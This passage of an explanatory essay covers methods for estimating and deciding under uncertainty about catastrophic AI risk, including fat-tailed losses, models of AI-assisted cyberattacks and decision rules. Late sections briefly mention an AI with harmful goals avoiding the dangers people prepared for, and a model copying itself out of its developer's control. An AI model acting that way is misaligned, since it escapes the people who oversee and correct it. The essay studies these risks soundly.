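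Past losses are a poor guide to the true average loss when the exponent is close to 1. With an exponent of 1.1, one incident in a thousand costs more than about $534 million, and these incidents account for 53% of the true average of $11 million. A record of 100 incidents has a 90% chance of containing none of them. The average of such a record will typically be about $5 million, and the next incident of that size would at least double it.

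Risk managers use expected shortfall, the mean loss in the worst few percent of cases. If one AI system causes $10 million of damage every year, and another causes $1 billion in one year out of 100 and none in the rest, both average $10 million a year. But the expected shortfall for the worst 1% of years is $10 million for the first and $1 billion for the second.

The table applies both measures to the power law, in millions of dollars:

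| Exponent | Median loss | Average loss | Loss exceeded in 1% of incidents | Expected shortfall, worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 7 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 1.5 | 1.6 | 3 | 22 | 65 |
| 1.1 | 1.9 | 11 | 66 | 724 |
| 1.05 | 1.9 | 21 | 80 | 1,687 |
| 1 | 2 | Infinite | 100 | Infinite |

Lowering the exponent from 1.1 to 1.05 hardly changes the median and raises the one-in-a-hundred loss by about a fifth, but it more than doubles the expected shortfall. Someone who knew only about ordinary incidents could not tell the two cases apart.

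### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that fat tails can make ordinary cost-benefit analysis impossible. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he asked how much people today should give up to guarantee one extra unit of consumption in a future that climate change might ruin. His "dismal theorem" gives conditions under which this amount has no limit.

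One condition is a fat tail, which Weitzman derived from ignorance about a distribution's spread. A bell curve with a known spread has thin tails. But people have to estimate the spread from a limited record, and if they don't rule out very large spreads in advance, averaging over all possible spreads produces a fat-tailed curve. With six past observations, for example, the chance of a result ten standard deviations below average is roughly one in 10,000, compared with about one in 10²³ if the spread were known.

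The theorem also assumes that an extra dollar becomes more valuable without limit as people get poorer, and that consumption can fall arbitrarily close to zero. As a simplified example, suppose the value of an extra dollar quadruples each time consumption halves, a common assumption in economics, and the chance of exactly $n$ halvings is 1% divided by $n^3$. One halving then adds 0.01 × 4, or 0.04, to the expected value of an extra dollar. Ten halvings have a chance of only one in 100,000 but add about 10, and twenty halvings add 1.4 million. The total is infinite because the probabilities fall too slowly to offset the quadrupling. With a thin tail, they would fall fast enough to keep the total finite.

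William Nordhaus, who developed one of the best-known economic models of climate change, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. He particularly objected to the assumption that zero consumption is infinitely bad. It implies that the world should spend most of its income to deflect a killer asteroid, however tiny the chance of its hitting Earth, and hardly anyone would accept that policy. Critics also point out that people can learn about a danger and change course. This is less reassuring for AI if people understand a system's effects only when it is too late to intervene, as Kolt and colleagues warn may happen.

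Weitzman accepted that a lower limit on consumption makes the total finite, but he thought the answer would then depend on the limit. In the example, the total is 0.2 if consumption stops falling after five halvings, at about 3% of today's level, and 16 if it stops after ten, at 0.1%. So Nordhaus is right that the theorem does not justify unlimited spending, but an analyst still has to defend a choice of limit that can change the answer nearly 80-fold. Estimates of deaths from AI have a natural limit of about eight billion if they count only people alive today, but no obvious limit if they include future generations.

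### Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

SaferAI adapted the IDEA protocol for questioning experts about AI and has used it to estimate losses from cybercrime. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack. They range from an amateur with a budget of up to $1,000 redirecting a company's invoice payments to a leading state's cyber unit stealing missile designs. The other seven are data theft with bought passwords, the theft of passwords for resale, attacks that knock online services offline, ransomware against small and against large companies, and sabotage of small and of large electricity networks.

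Each model multiplies four factors:

$$\text{annual loss} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times P(\text{success}) \times \text{damage per success}.$$

The probability of success is also estimated in steps, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 tactics that attackers use. The estimate assumes that an attack fails unless every relevant tactic works.

For ransomware against small companies, Murray and colleagues first estimated the loss without useful AI. They assumed that ten criminal groups each make 200 attempts a year, that 6.4% of the attempts succeed, and that each success costs about $0.8 million:

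$$10 \times 200 \times 0.064 \times \$0.8\text{ million} \approx \$102\text{ million a year}.$$

The $0.8 million consists of $650,000 for recovery and $165,000 for ransom. The ransom figure already depends on a guess about the tail. In a survey by the security company Sophos, the average payment for companies of this size was $106,000. Murray and colleagues treated this average as a median and multiplied it by about five, because the mean ransom demand in an earlier survey had been about five times the median. They then assumed that 30% of victims pay.

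They repeated the estimates for two levels of AI, defined by performance on two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench. The first level was the best AI available in October 2025, which solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. The second was a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both. At both levels, they assumed that attackers could get around the AI's safeguards and that defenders did not improve. The expected loss was higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios at the October 2025 level, and rose again with the hypothetical AI.

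These are the simulated totals for ransomware against small companies, using estimates from language models:

| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of October 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| Solves every task | $30 million | $196 million | $2.91 billion |

The $102 million baseline came from multiplying four single figures, while the $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution whose mean is much higher. The difference between them therefore does not mean that AI added only $1 million. Murray and colleagues describe all their results as illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

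### Experts and their stand-ins

The baseline figures came from past incidents, industry reports and similar data, and a cybersecurity expert reviewed each model. Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small companies. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts for this. Nine took part, and each had to give 50 sets of estimates in each of two rounds. For the other eight scenarios, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered as five invented experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

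The language model also made estimates for the scenario that the human experts had assessed. Its probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. But its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. Such errors compound when the quantities are multiplied. If the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage were each 70% too low, the total would be too low by a factor of 37. The human experts expected AI to increase the total loss by much more than the language model estimated, in some cases by over ten times as much.

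The language model also predicted that the AI of October 2025 would reduce losses from state espionage and from ransomware against large companies. Its stated reason was that current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues found another cause. The language model often replaced wide, lopsided intervals with narrower, more symmetrical ones.

Narrowing an interval in this way can lower the mean even if the most likely value stays the same. Murray and colleagues represented quantities with a PERT distribution, whose mean is

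$$\frac{\text{lowest} + 4 \times \text{most likely} + \text{highest}}{6}.$$

Suppose the damage from an attack is between $0.1 million and $5 million, and most likely $0.6 million. The mean is $1.25 million. If an estimator keeps the most likely value but narrows the limits to $0.3 million and $0.9 million, the mean falls to $0.6 million. The estimated risk falls by about half, although nobody has given a reason to expect less harm from a typical attack.

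### Why the spread grows

In almost all scenarios, the distribution of the total loss gets wider as AI improves. This is partly arithmetic, since doubling every possible loss also doubles the gap between the lowest and highest. In the table for small companies, the 95th percentile is about 200 times the 5th at the October 2025 level, but 96 times the 5th when AI can solve every task. The language model's uncertainty therefore shrank relative to the size of the loss, even though it grew in dollars.

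The human experts' answers are better evidence than the language model's that uncertainty grows with AI capability. Murray and colleagues rescaled the distributions so that the middle half of each had the same width, and the experts' tails still became heavier with each increase in capability. The language model's tails showed no clear pattern. The experts may have been less sure about AI that nobody had yet seen, which would explain their heavier tails, but nine people's answers about one kind of attack cannot establish a general rule.

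Murray and colleagues then tested whether one of the four factors caused most of the uncertainty. They held each factor fixed in turn and measured how much the distribution of the total changed. All four contributed to a similar degree, so research that settled only one of them could still leave a wide range. Suppose, for illustration, that the factors are independent and lognormally distributed, and that the top of each factor's 80% interval is ten times the bottom. The top of the 80% interval for the total is then 100 times the bottom. Learning one factor exactly only reduces this to 54 times.

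These distributions describe uncertainty about the average annual loss, which can be very different from the loss in any one year. For example, if an attack on an electricity network has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost $10 billion, the average annual loss is $100 million, but the loss in any given year would be either zero or $10 billion. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm exceeds a certain amount.

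### Catastrophe stories for underwriters

All nine models start from a kind of attack that someone has already thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to find kinds that no one has thought of yet. One group would write detailed stories of AI catastrophes, and a separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate how often each might happen and what it would cost.

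Carpenter and colleagues base their approach on an existing exercise in American terrorism insurance. The government asks insurers to estimate their losses from an invented attack, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 on a Tuesday morning. The description includes the amount of explosive and the wind direction, so insurers can check which of their customers the cloud would reach. Carpenter and colleagues sketch an AI equivalent, in which a terrorist uses an AI model to make a nerve agent and releases it in the New York subway, where 5,000 people ride in the contaminated cars.

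They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that, as they put it, only God knows. Each round of the process moves one catastrophe from the third group to the second. The underwriters price it and update their estimates for any real events. An agency then publishes the story with a revised total and commissions the next one.

For each kind of catastrophe, the total loss by time $t$ is

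$$J(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N(t)} Z_i,$$

where $N(t)$ is the number of events so far and $Z_i$ is the loss from event $i$. Events arrive at random with an average rate of $\lambda$ a year, and each costs $\xi$ on average, so the expected annual loss is $\lambda\xi$. An event that happens once in 200 years and costs $40 billion adds $200 million a year. The full model also includes slow, continuous changes in risk, which the process deliberately ignores.

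Carpenter and colleagues compare this process with an analyst who doesn't systematically imagine new catastrophes. If that analyst takes account of a fraction $\pi$ of an imagined risk, the estimate of the expected annual loss is too low by

$$(1-\pi)\lambda\xi.$$

In the example, an analyst who allows for a quarter of the risk misses $150 million a year and underestimates how much the losses vary. Carpenter and colleagues expect the largest gains in the early rounds, before other people have begun to imagine the same dangers.

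These gains follow largely from the assumption that the underwriters are right on average. If they overestimate the risk from a frightening story, the process can make the total estimate worse, as Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge. To guard against this, they keep the writers and underwriters separate, so that the underwriters can give a vivid story a very low probability. The terrorism exercise is a precedent for only half of this work, because insurers mainly estimate how much they would lose, not how likely the attack is. Detail makes the loss easier to estimate but complicates the probability. The chance of a bomb on that exact corner at that exact hour is practically zero, so the underwriters would have to estimate the chance of any attack similar enough for the story to represent it, without counting the same attack under two stories.

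Other parts of the model fit AI less well. It treats catastrophes as independent, although discovering one new method of attack could lead to a series of catastrophes. Carpenter and colleagues point out that an AI system with harmful goals might avoid the actions that people had imagined and prepared for. They suggest keeping some of the stories secret, which would make the estimates harder for outsiders to check.

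### What modellers have not solved

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to model catastrophic AI misuse and some forms of loss of control. Murray and Lohn co-wrote the report, so some of its criticisms come from people who build such models or propose alternatives to them.

The experts had not agreed on how to structure a risk model. Engineers can trace a disaster back to its causes with a fault tree, follow events forward from a first failure with an event tree, or connect many causes in a network. Nobody has established which method suits which AI risk, and when two groups use different methods for the same risk, their results are hard to compare.

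Most current models also assume that their inputs are independent, which is rarely justified. Checking this gets harder as models grow, because five inputs form ten pairs to check, while ten inputs form 45. The assumption matters most in the tail. In the earlier example of four independent factors, the top of the interval for the total was 100 times the bottom. If all four rose and fell together, the top would be 10,000 times the bottom. Murray and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping each expert's answers together, as Bates did when he multiplied each person's own six answers. This does not capture causes that would raise several factors at once, unless the expert allowed for them.

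None of the available data is good enough alone. Test scores show what an AI system can do, but not how often people will use that ability to cause harm. Reports of past incidents often omit whether AI played a part, and their damage figures vary so much between sources that it is hard to check a model against them. Experts can fill some of the gaps, but they have to rely on the same unreliable data. Jackson and colleagues add that a baseline without AI will become harder to find as attackers use AI in less obvious ways. Future modellers may then need experiments that compare people working with and without AI.

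### Common faults in estimates of the worst losses

Analysts sometimes choose a thin-tailed curve because it is easy to work with. A lognormal curve, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve, can have the same median and 90th percentile as the earlier power law with an exponent of 1.1 and a smallest loss of $1 million. Records of ordinary incidents might not distinguish the two, but the chance of a loss above $1 billion is about one in 50 million under the lognormal and one in 2,000 under the power law. The average losses are $3.6 million and $11 million, respectively.

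The assumption can also be hard to spot. Carpenter and colleagues mention distributions with extreme losses as a strength of their framework, but their proofs use the moment-generating function, which requires the loss, its square and all its higher powers to have finite averages. That condition rules out every power law, as well as the kind of tail that produces Weitzman's infinite result.

Another fault is to limit the losses without giving a reason. With an exponent of 0.8 and a smallest loss of $1 million, counting no incident as more than $1 billion gives an average of about $16 million. Raising the limit to $1 trillion gives $75 million, and raising it to $100 trillion, most of the world's annual economic output, gives $195 million. A limit can be reasonable for a particular purpose. An AI company cannot pay out more than it owns, for example, but a government using that limit would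 leave out all the losses the public has to bear. In Murray and colleagues' models, the limits on damage come from fitting a bounded curve to each expert's interval. They say that damage per attack probably has a fat tail and recommend modelling that tail separately.

Fitting a tail to small incidents and extending it to a catastrophe is also risky. Suppose an analyst has 50 incidents that cost between $1 million and $100 million, and estimates a power-law exponent of 1.05. The standard error is about 0.15, so exponents of 0.9 and 1.2 both fit the data reasonably well. The average loss is $6 million with an exponent of 1.2 and infinite with 0.9. The chance that an incident costs more than $1 trillion is 63 times higher with 0.9 than with 1.2. More incidents of the same size would narrow that gap, but they would not show that the same curve applies to a catastrophe. A trillion-dollar loss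 would probably come from a different cause, such as an attack that disabled several electricity networks at once, rather than from an unusually large case of ransomware against a small company. The 50 incidents contain no information about how likely such an attack is.

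## Choosing an action when the estimate is wide

A wide estimate doesn't always make a decision hard. Suppose a policy costs 1 unit (a billion dollars, say) and halves the chance of a loss of 100. If the chance of the loss is $p$, the policy saves $50p$ on average, so it pays whenever $p$ is above 2%. An official whose range ran from 3% to 60% could adopt it without narrowing the range at all. The trouble starts when the range includes 2%, as it does for the two camps in the adversarial collaboration, with their medians of 0.12% and 20%. These are the expected losses, including the policy's cost:

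| | If the risk is 0.12% | If the risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.12 | 20 |
| Adopt the policy | 1.06 | 11 |

The standard rule is to choose the option with the lowest expected loss. It does best on average over many separate decisions and never passes up a certain gain, as the person in Elga's example did by refusing both bets. But it needs a single probability, so the answer here depends on how the estimates are pooled. The policy cuts the expected loss from 10.1 to 6.0 at the arithmetic mean of 10.1%, but raises it from 1.7 to 1.9 at the geometric mean of odds, 1.7%. The policy is worth adopting for anyone who gives the concerned group more than a 9.5% chance of being right, but the rule provides no way to choose that weight.

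### Planning for the worst probability

Other rules work with the range directly. Maximin, in the version that the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler formalised in 1989, evaluates each option at the probability in the range that is worst for that option. The policy's worst expected loss is 11 and doing nothing's is 20, so maximin selects the policy.

This rule fits the choices of Ellsberg's respondents. Judged by worst-case odds, a bet on red (1/3) is better than a bet on black (zero), and a bet on "black or yellow" (2/3) is better than a bet on "red or yellow" (1/3).

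An older form of maximin, which compares the worst outcomes instead of the worst probabilities, would reject the policy. The policy doesn't rule out the disaster, so the worst outcome is a loss of 101 with the policy and 100 without it. Anyone who appeals to "the worst case" in an argument about AI should therefore say which version they mean.

The main weakness of maximin is that only the most pessimistic probability counts. At 20% the policy prevents an expected loss of 10, so maximin recommends it even if it costs 9.9, although someone who gives each camp even odds would expect it to save only 5. If one more forecaster joined the panel and answered 50%, maximin would recommend the policy even if it cost almost 25. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) object in *Tough enough?* that such rules give no weight to the moderate probabilities in the set. If two policies did equally well at both ends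 of a range but very differently in the middle, maximin would rank them equally.

### Minimising regret

Regret is the difference between an option's outcome and that of the best available option. If the risk is 0.12%, adopting the policy has a regret of 1.06 − 0.12, or 0.94. If the risk is 20%, doing nothing has a regret of 20 − 11, or 9. Minimax regret means choosing the option with the smaller maximum regret, so it also favours the policy.

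*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies this rule to climate models whose structure experts dispute. The rule is appealing because the analyst must consider what happens if each option, including caution, turns out to be wrong. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of such methods, describes maximin as often too conservative and minimax regret as less so. The policy example supports this. If the policy cost 9.9, the largest possible regret would be 9.84 from adopting it and only 0.1 from doing nothing, so an analyst using minimax regret would not adopt it.

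Minimax regret switches options at a cost of about 5, exactly where someone who believed the midpoint of the range would switch. The two switch at the same point whenever there are only two options and the losses rise linearly with the probability. In such cases minimax regret only appears to avoid choosing a probability. It leads to the same choice as the midpoint, so it depends just as much on the ends of the range.

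Minimax regret can also change its verdict when somebody adds an option that nobody should take. Suppose a third option is to rush out an AI system, which brings a benefit of 15 but triples the chance of the loss. At 20% this leads to a net loss of 45, so its regret is 34 and the rule rejects it. But at 0.12% it would have brought a net gain of 14.64, which raises the regret of the other two:

| | Maximum regret, two options | Maximum regret, three options |
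|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 9 | 14.76 |
| Adopt the policy | 0.94 | 15.70 |
| Rush the release | – | 34 |

Doing nothing is now the best option under the rule, although the policy's costs and benefits haven't changed. A company could exploit this in a negotiation by adding a reckless proposal to the list.

### Waiting for agreement, and paying to learn

A stricter rule accepts an option only if it is best at every probability in the range. Doing nothing is best at 0.12% and the policy is best at 20%, so neither qualifies. Nobody who accepts the range can dispute an option that the rule accepts. But a single extreme probability can keep any option from qualifying, and a government without a recommendation usually carries on as before, which here means doing nothing. A looser rule permits any option that is best at some probability in the range, but it permits both options here, so it doesn't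 help the government choose between them either.

The obvious way out is to find out which camp is right. If the two values are equally likely, the best choice without further evidence is the policy, with an expected loss of 6.03. Someone who could learn the truth first would do nothing at 0.12% and adopt the policy at 20%:

$$\tfrac12(0.12)+\tfrac12(11)=5.56.$$

Learning the truth is therefore worth 0.47 units (6.03 − 5.56). All of the gain comes from the cases in which the policy would have been a waste.

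Information is worth most to people who are nearly undecided. Learning the truth is worth up to 0.72 to someone whose estimate is 1.7%, and up to 0.85 to someone at exactly 2%. Information that can't change the choice is worth nothing for this decision. The participants in the adversarial collaboration expected one of their best questions to bring a typical pair of opponents only 1.2 percentage points closer together, and a shift of that size would not take anyone from 10.1% to below 2%.

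The loss from waiting for a study can also exceed the value of its findings. If the policy cannot start until the study ends, and the risk is really 20%, each tenth of the risk that falls during the study means 1 unit of lost protection. If the two camps are equally likely to be right, acting at once is better when more than about 9% of the risk would come before the study ends. Where a government can cancel a policy and recover most of its cost, it can act first and study afterwards.

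### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

Under expected value, a decision can also depend on a theory that almost nobody believes, a problem that research may not fix. Suppose an analyst gives a one-in-a-billion chance to a theory on which the loss is 10¹⁵ rather than 100, because it includes everyone who might ever live. This adds a million units to the expected loss, and a policy that halves that chance becomes worth half a million. The dispute between 0.12% and 20% then no longer matters to the decision.

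Ignoring probabilities below some cutoff would prevent this, but the result depends on how finely the analyst divides the possibilities. A cutoff of one in 100,000 would eliminate a 1% risk made up of 10,000 separate scenarios, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Limiting the size of the loss considered works better, though the choice of limit can determine the result, as it did in the dispute between Weitzman and Nordhaus.

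Governments may be able to justify action without counting the vast losses to future generations. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes than they do. They also point out that the argument from future generations goes too far, because it would support reducing existential risk even if doing so placed extreme burdens on people alive today.

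### Jones on how much to spend

The economist Charles Jones makes such a calculation for AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from the value of about $10 million that American agencies put on a life when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the country's annual GDP per person of about $85,000. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3%.

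The $100,000 is what it would be worth to remove the whole risk. How much to spend also depends on how much risk the money removes. In Jones's model, the risk that remains is equivalent to

$$\delta = \delta_0\left[(1-\varphi)+\varphi\,(1-\xi)^{Ts}\right],$$

where $\delta_0$ is the risk with no spending, $\varphi$ is the share of it that money can remove, $s$ is the fraction of GDP spent each year, and $T$ is the number of years before the danger arrives. The last input, $\xi$, is the fraction of the removable risk that one full year's GDP would eliminate. His baseline is a 1% risk, half of it removable, with ten years to prepare and $\xi$ at 50%. The model's best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Changing one input at a time gives these results:

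| Input changed | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Count one future generation as large as today's | 29.5% |

Jones then drew the inputs at random 10 million times, with the risk anywhere from 0% to 2% and the share of it that spending could remove anywhere from 0% to 100%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the draws and zero in 33.1%, mostly where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. Letting the risk go as high as 10% raised the average to 20.7% of GDP.

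Jones found the best spending for each draw and averaged the results to get 8.1%, which assumes that the government learns the true inputs before it chooses. The figure therefore doesn't quite answer the question in the paper's title. A government that has to choose first should look for the single level of spending with the best expected result across all the draws. In the policy example, the best spending is 0 at one end of the range and 1 at the other. Their average is 0.5, but the best single choice at even odds is 1.

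More seriously, the recommended spending fails a simple cost-benefit check using the paper's own figures. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. It lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The March 2025 version of the model appears to measure the value of life in years of income but spending in ten-year periods, which would undercount the cost tenfold. With both in years, the best spending is zero at the baseline and in most of the random draws. It would be 15.8% only if the risk were 10% instead of 1%.

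This does not show that spending on AI safety is a waste. The baseline assumes that spending a year of national output would remove only a quarter of the total risk, and early research could be far cheaper than that. In the corrected baseline, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4%, which is well within the range between the two camps. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he could not say exactly what the right number was.

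### The cost of delay

The spending model assumes that AI will arrive. A precaution that delays AI may also delay medical treatments and economic growth, and those delays can cause deaths too. In earlier work, Jones asked what risk of extinction would be worth accepting if AI raised growth to 10% a year. He found that if AI also reduced mortality, fairly large risks could be worth taking. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, an essay that extends that earlier model, adds the options of pausing deployment to work on safety and of growing without advanced AI. Both options weaken the case for accepting high risks. If a society could also deploy later, comparing only deploying now with never deploying therefore makes the risk look more acceptable than it is.

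Counting the harm of delay can reverse the decision on a policy. Suppose it raises the loss caused by the policy itself from 1 to 6. At a risk of 10.1%, the policy prevents an expected loss of only 5, so it is no longer worth adopting on average, or under minimax regret. It is still the better choice under maximin, because the worst expected loss is 16 with the policy and 20 without it. But if 6 is only a best guess and the true figure could be anywhere from 1 to 12, planning for 12 raises the policy's worst expected loss to 22, making it the worse choice under maximin too. An analyst who assumes the worst about AI but uses a best guess for delay, or the reverse, has determined much of the answer before applying the rule.

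### Robust Decision Making

All these rules start from a fixed list of options and a fixed range. Robust Decision Making, which Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, instead uses the uncertainty to improve the options. Lempert describes it as reversing the usual order. Analysts start with a proposed strategy rather than an agreed forecast, test the strategy under many conditions, and use its failures to design a better one.

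Mogensen and Thorstad explain the method through a study from 2000, in which David Robalino and Lempert asked whether governments should combine carbon taxes with subsidies for energy-saving technology. The study went as follows:

1. Build a model. Theirs simulated many energy users whose choices affected the economy and one another's later choices.
2. List the policies: a tax, a subsidy, or both.
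3. Set plausible limits for each input. Some inputs were well known, such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the air before industrialisation. Others had only a range.
4. Choose a manageable set of futures. A search algorithm picked 1,611 combinations of inputs to represent the full range, and the analysts then varied the five inputs that mattered most to the decision.
5. Run every policy in every future and record its regret.
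6. Find the conditions that separate success from failure. The combined policy could do better than the tax alone if users had different preferences and either the technology got cheaper with scale or people learned about it by using it.
7. Search the full range for futures that contradict the result, then revise the policies or the futures and repeat.

Robalino and Lempert used probabilities only after running the simulations. They mapped which policy was better for each pair of probabilities, one for severe climate damage and one for an economy that doesn't fit the textbook assumptions about learning and scale. The combined policy was better when both probabilities were moderate or high. Two officials with different forecasts could use the same map to see whether their disagreement affected the choice.

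A small version of this analysis is possible for the AI policy. If the policy prevents a fraction $e$ of the risk and costs $c$, it is worth adopting when $p$ is above $c/(100e)$. At a cost of 1, the break-even risk is 10% if the policy prevents a tenth of the risk and 1.1% if it prevents nine tenths. Evidence about how well the policy works could therefore be enough to decide whether to adopt it, even for someone who cannot narrow the estimate of $p$.

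The failures also suggest a better option. Suppose the government pays 0.2 to prepare but adopts the policy only after an agreed warning sign, too late to prevent the first 5% of the risk. Its regret is 0.2 if the risk is 0.12% and 0.7 if the risk is 20%, so its worst-case regret is lower than the 0.94 for acting at once. This assumes that the warning always comes when the risk is 20% and never when it is 0.12%. If the warning comes only half the time when the risk is 20%, the average regret in that case rises to about 5, and acting at once has the lower worst-case regret.

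### Proposals for frontier AI

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, proposes bringing this approach to the companies that build the most capable AI. He argues that their safety policies can control what one company releases but do not prepare anyone for a failure that extends beyond that company. One of his examples is a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself, leaving everyone unsure how dangerous it is.

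His remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel would write the scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would trigger a response, what they would do and what resources they would commit. A public authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans, and drills and real incidents would lead to new scenarios. Companies might have to post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act on their own triggers.

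Such a registry would only require companies to state what they would do if certain things happened, so they wouldn't have to agree on the probability of catastrophe. Mengesha cites experiments in which groups had to pay to avoid a disaster. Cooperation collapsed when the players did not know the threshold for disaster, partly because each expected the others to hold back. A registry might help by letting companies see each other's plans. But companies have reasons to resist, since publishing a trigger limits their freedom and mostly benefits others. The registry also uses only part of Robust Decision Making. It would compare plans in a limited set of written scenarios, without using a model to test them in thousands of futures.

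It is unclear whether anyone could build a good enough model of AI catastrophe. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the suitability of Robust Decision Making for frontier AI as largely untested, and calls the main alternative, cost-benefit analysis, poorly suited to settings where safety is critical and uncertainty is high. A simulation of energy users can draw on decades of data about prices and consumption, while a simulation of AI catastrophe would need the same disputed steps as Carlsmith's chain. Running 1,611 versions of it would not reveal a route to catastrophe that all the versions left out.

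### Good enough across the range

Users of Robust Decision Making often favour robust satisficing. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) defines this as deciding what outcome would be good enough, then choosing the option that achieves that outcome under the widest set of circumstances.

Suppose officials can tolerate an expected loss of up to 12. The policy meets that standard at any risk below 22%, which covers the whole range. Doing nothing meets it only up to a risk of 12%, or about 60% of the range, so the policy is more robust. If the limit is 1.5 instead, the policy meets it up to a risk of 1% and doing nothing up to 1.5%, so doing nothing is more robust. One weakness of the rule is therefore that the choice of limit can settle the decision. Another is that the rule doesn't account for how badly an option fails. An option that misses the standard slightly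 in a tenth of cases counts the same as one that ends in extinction in a tenth of cases.

Mogensen and Thorstad defend the rule against the charge that it relies on hidden probabilities. An analyst has to measure a range to say that an option works across "more" of it. An older, related rule, which picks the option that is best at the largest share of probabilities, shows why this is a problem. The policy is best between 2% and 20%, which is 91% of the range if every percentage point counts equally but 45% if every doubling does. Counting percentage points equally looks like giving each one the same chance of being true, which would commit the analyst to a single average probability.

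They reply that the probabilities in the range need not be rival candidates for the truth. If the evidence supports only a range, no single probability within it is the correct one, so the number of probabilities that favor an option doesn't show how likely those probabilities are to be right. They admit that this reply does not fit the common description of deep uncertainty as a case where the probabilities are "unknown", which suggests that a correct one exists. The reply also fails when the analyst counts possible futures instead of probabilities, because exactly one future will happen.

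They then use an analogy to voting to explain why people should choose options that are good enough instead of counting the cases where each option is best. Suppose 60% of voters want a tax combined with a subsidy and 40% want a tax alone. If the ballot lists two versions of the combined policy and voters can choose only one option, the 60% may split evenly between them, and the tax alone wins with 40%. Under approval voting, people vote for every option they find acceptable, so most supporters of one combined policy would also vote for the other. If each probability counts as one vote for the option that is best under it, similar policies can split the vote in the same way. The danger is greater here because analysts can divide any policy into as many versions as they like.

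This argument works only if the standard stays fixed when the list of options changes. Lempert and colleagues usually define "good enough" as low regret, which brings back the problem with the rushed release. Mogensen and Thorstad recommend an absolute standard instead, and think it suits catastrophes better. If the planet became uninhabitable and nobody could have prevented it, the regret would be zero, but the outcome would still be a catastrophe.

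They don't claim to have shown that the rule is correct. Approval voting may beat plurality voting and still be worse than some other method. There is also little evidence from experience, since the rule is meant for decisions whose results take decades to appear.

### Scenarios without probabilities

Planners can also describe several futures without saying how likely each one is. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), does this. It describes four futures for 2030, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and gives variations on each. The British government's *AI Scenarios 2030* has five scenarios, grouped by whether progress slows, continues or takes off. Scenarios within a group differ in, for example, how widely people use AI, what happens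 to jobs and how far countries cooperate.

Xavier (2026) reports in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* that the OECD considered the evidence too weak to rule out any of its four scenarios. He wants public institutions to design rules that would work whether progress slows, continues or accelerates. They would monitor what AI can do and agree in advance on triggers for stricter controls, such as independent review or suspending a system. He intends this to avoid both risks in what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the evidence dilemma, in which acting early may lock in bad rules and waiting may leave people unprotected.

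Scenarios let people plan together without first agreeing on a forecast, and they help most with actions that are useful in every future. A system for reporting AI incidents, for example, is cheap and would be worth having even if progress stalled. Scenarios help less with expensive actions that are worthwhile in only some futures. Suppose the chance of the loss is 0.12% if progress stalls, 1% if it slows, 5% if it continues and 20% if it accelerates (invented figures). The policy is worth its cost only in the last two scenarios. A government can't decide whether to adopt it by counting scenarios, because the number on each side depends on how the scenario writers divided up the future.

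Readers will probably supply weights anyway, perhaps by treating all four futures as equally likely or the middle ones as the forecast. Scenarios without weights are also hard to update. METR's finding in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had sped up is some evidence against an early stall and for acceleration, but planners who refuse to use probabilities can only keep a scenario or drop it. Ord's advice to prepare for both early and late arrival has the same form as scenario planning, but he gives each period a probability, so he can judge how much effort to put into each.

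## How laws and company safety policies use the estimates

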